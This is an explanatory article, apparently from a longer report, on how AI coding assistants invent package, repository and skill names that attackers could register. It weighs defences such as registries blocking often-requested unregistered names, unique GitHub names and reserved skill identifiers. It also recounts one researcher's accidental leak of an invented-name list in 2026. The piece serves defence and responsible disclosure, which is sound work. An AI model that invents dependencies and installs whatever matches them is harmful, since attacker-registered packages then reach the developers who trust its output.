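The idea is older than AI coding assistants. Coghlan (2017), in *Malicious packages on PyPI*, supported an automatic list of names that people often request but nobody has registered, which would need an administrator's approval. Richard Jones also liked the idea, but pointed out that PyPI's administrators were already behind, with 219 open support tickets. Coghlan agreed that the system would have to be almost entirely automatic.

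The logs would also be useful to attackers, but a registry can use them without publishing them. It could count the requests internally, block the most requested names and delete the rest of the data. A leak would then do less harm, because the names most useful to attackers would already be blocked.

Deciding which names to block would be harder, because failed requests also come from typing errors, automated tools and companies whose installers look for private packages on the public registry. In The Register's *LLMs can’t stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything* (2025), Larson said it is probably impossible to count the attempts that hallucinations cause without more openness from model providers.

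When a registry decides which names to block, though, it may not matter much why people request them. A frequently requested name is dangerous if a stranger registers it, whether people got it from a model or a typing error, and blocking the names of private packages would also prevent dependency confusion. A bigger problem is that anyone could get a name blocked by requesting it thousands of times, so the registry would have to count separate users and let developers appeal.

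### Unique names for repositories and skills

When agents clone a repository, they often give the correct project name but the wrong owner. Spira and colleagues suggest that GitHub could require every repository name to be unique, either by removing owners from addresses or by preventing a second owner from using an existing name. An attacker could then no longer publish a repository with a famous project's name under an owner name that agents wrongly guess.

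This would break forking, a basic feature of GitHub. Developers routinely make their own copy of a project, called a fork, which normally keeps the original name. Thousands of people also give the same plain names to unrelated projects, such as personal websites. Somebody would have to decide who keeps each name, and most of the people who lost theirs would have done nothing wrong.

Unique names don't solve the problem by themselves. Package names on PyPI are already unique, and so are skill identifiers on ClawHub, but models still invent both. If GitHub removed owners from its addresses, an attacker could still register a project name that a model got slightly wrong.

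GitHub could make a smaller change, such as holding a new repository for review if it has the same name as a trending project, isn't a fork and comes from a new account. Many of the wrong guesses on ClawHub were the obvious identifier for a skill's display name, so the marketplace could make an even simpler change by reserving that identifier for the skill's owner. This would need at most one extra name per skill.

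### What researchers publish and withhold

Researchers usually withhold the names they find, as Spracklen and colleagues did. The invented names in the latest version of Churilov's paper belong to npm scopes that already have owners, so outsiders can't register them. He was less careful in earlier versions, where he printed 18 names from the shared list.

His full list became public by accident the day after he reported it:

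| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Churilov reports the list to PyPI Security and Socket |
| 30 April | He adds it to his public repository by mistake, and an open archive stores a copy |
| 23 July | He notices the mistake and informs Socket |
| 26 July | Someone makes a public copy of the repository, including the list |
| August | He deletes the list from the current files, but it remains in the repository's history and the archive |
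| 7 November | He removes it from the history, restricts the archive and informs PyPI Security |

The list was therefore public for more than six months, though he found no detectable effect on registrations. The slow response was a bigger problem than the original mistake. The public copy, which still exists, dates from three days after he noticed the problem, so it probably wouldn't include the list if he had deleted it from the repository at once. PyPI Security, which could have blocked the open names, didn't hear about the leak for another three months.

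Withholding a list of invented names gives limited protection, and it keeps the list from developers who might want to check against it. It would be better for the registry to block the names before the researcher publishes them.

That requires a registry that accepts such reports. PyPI has a security address, and a reply in *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry* invites people to email the administrators lists of misspelled names. Churilov found no equivalent at npm. Its security mailbox no longer took reports from outsiders, and its support site sent him to a programme that pays for reports of software flaws, which didn't suit an academic list of names. npm's malware form didn't fit either, because it starts from the page of an existing package and asks for the affected version. Socket was able to review the npm names, but only npm can reserve them.
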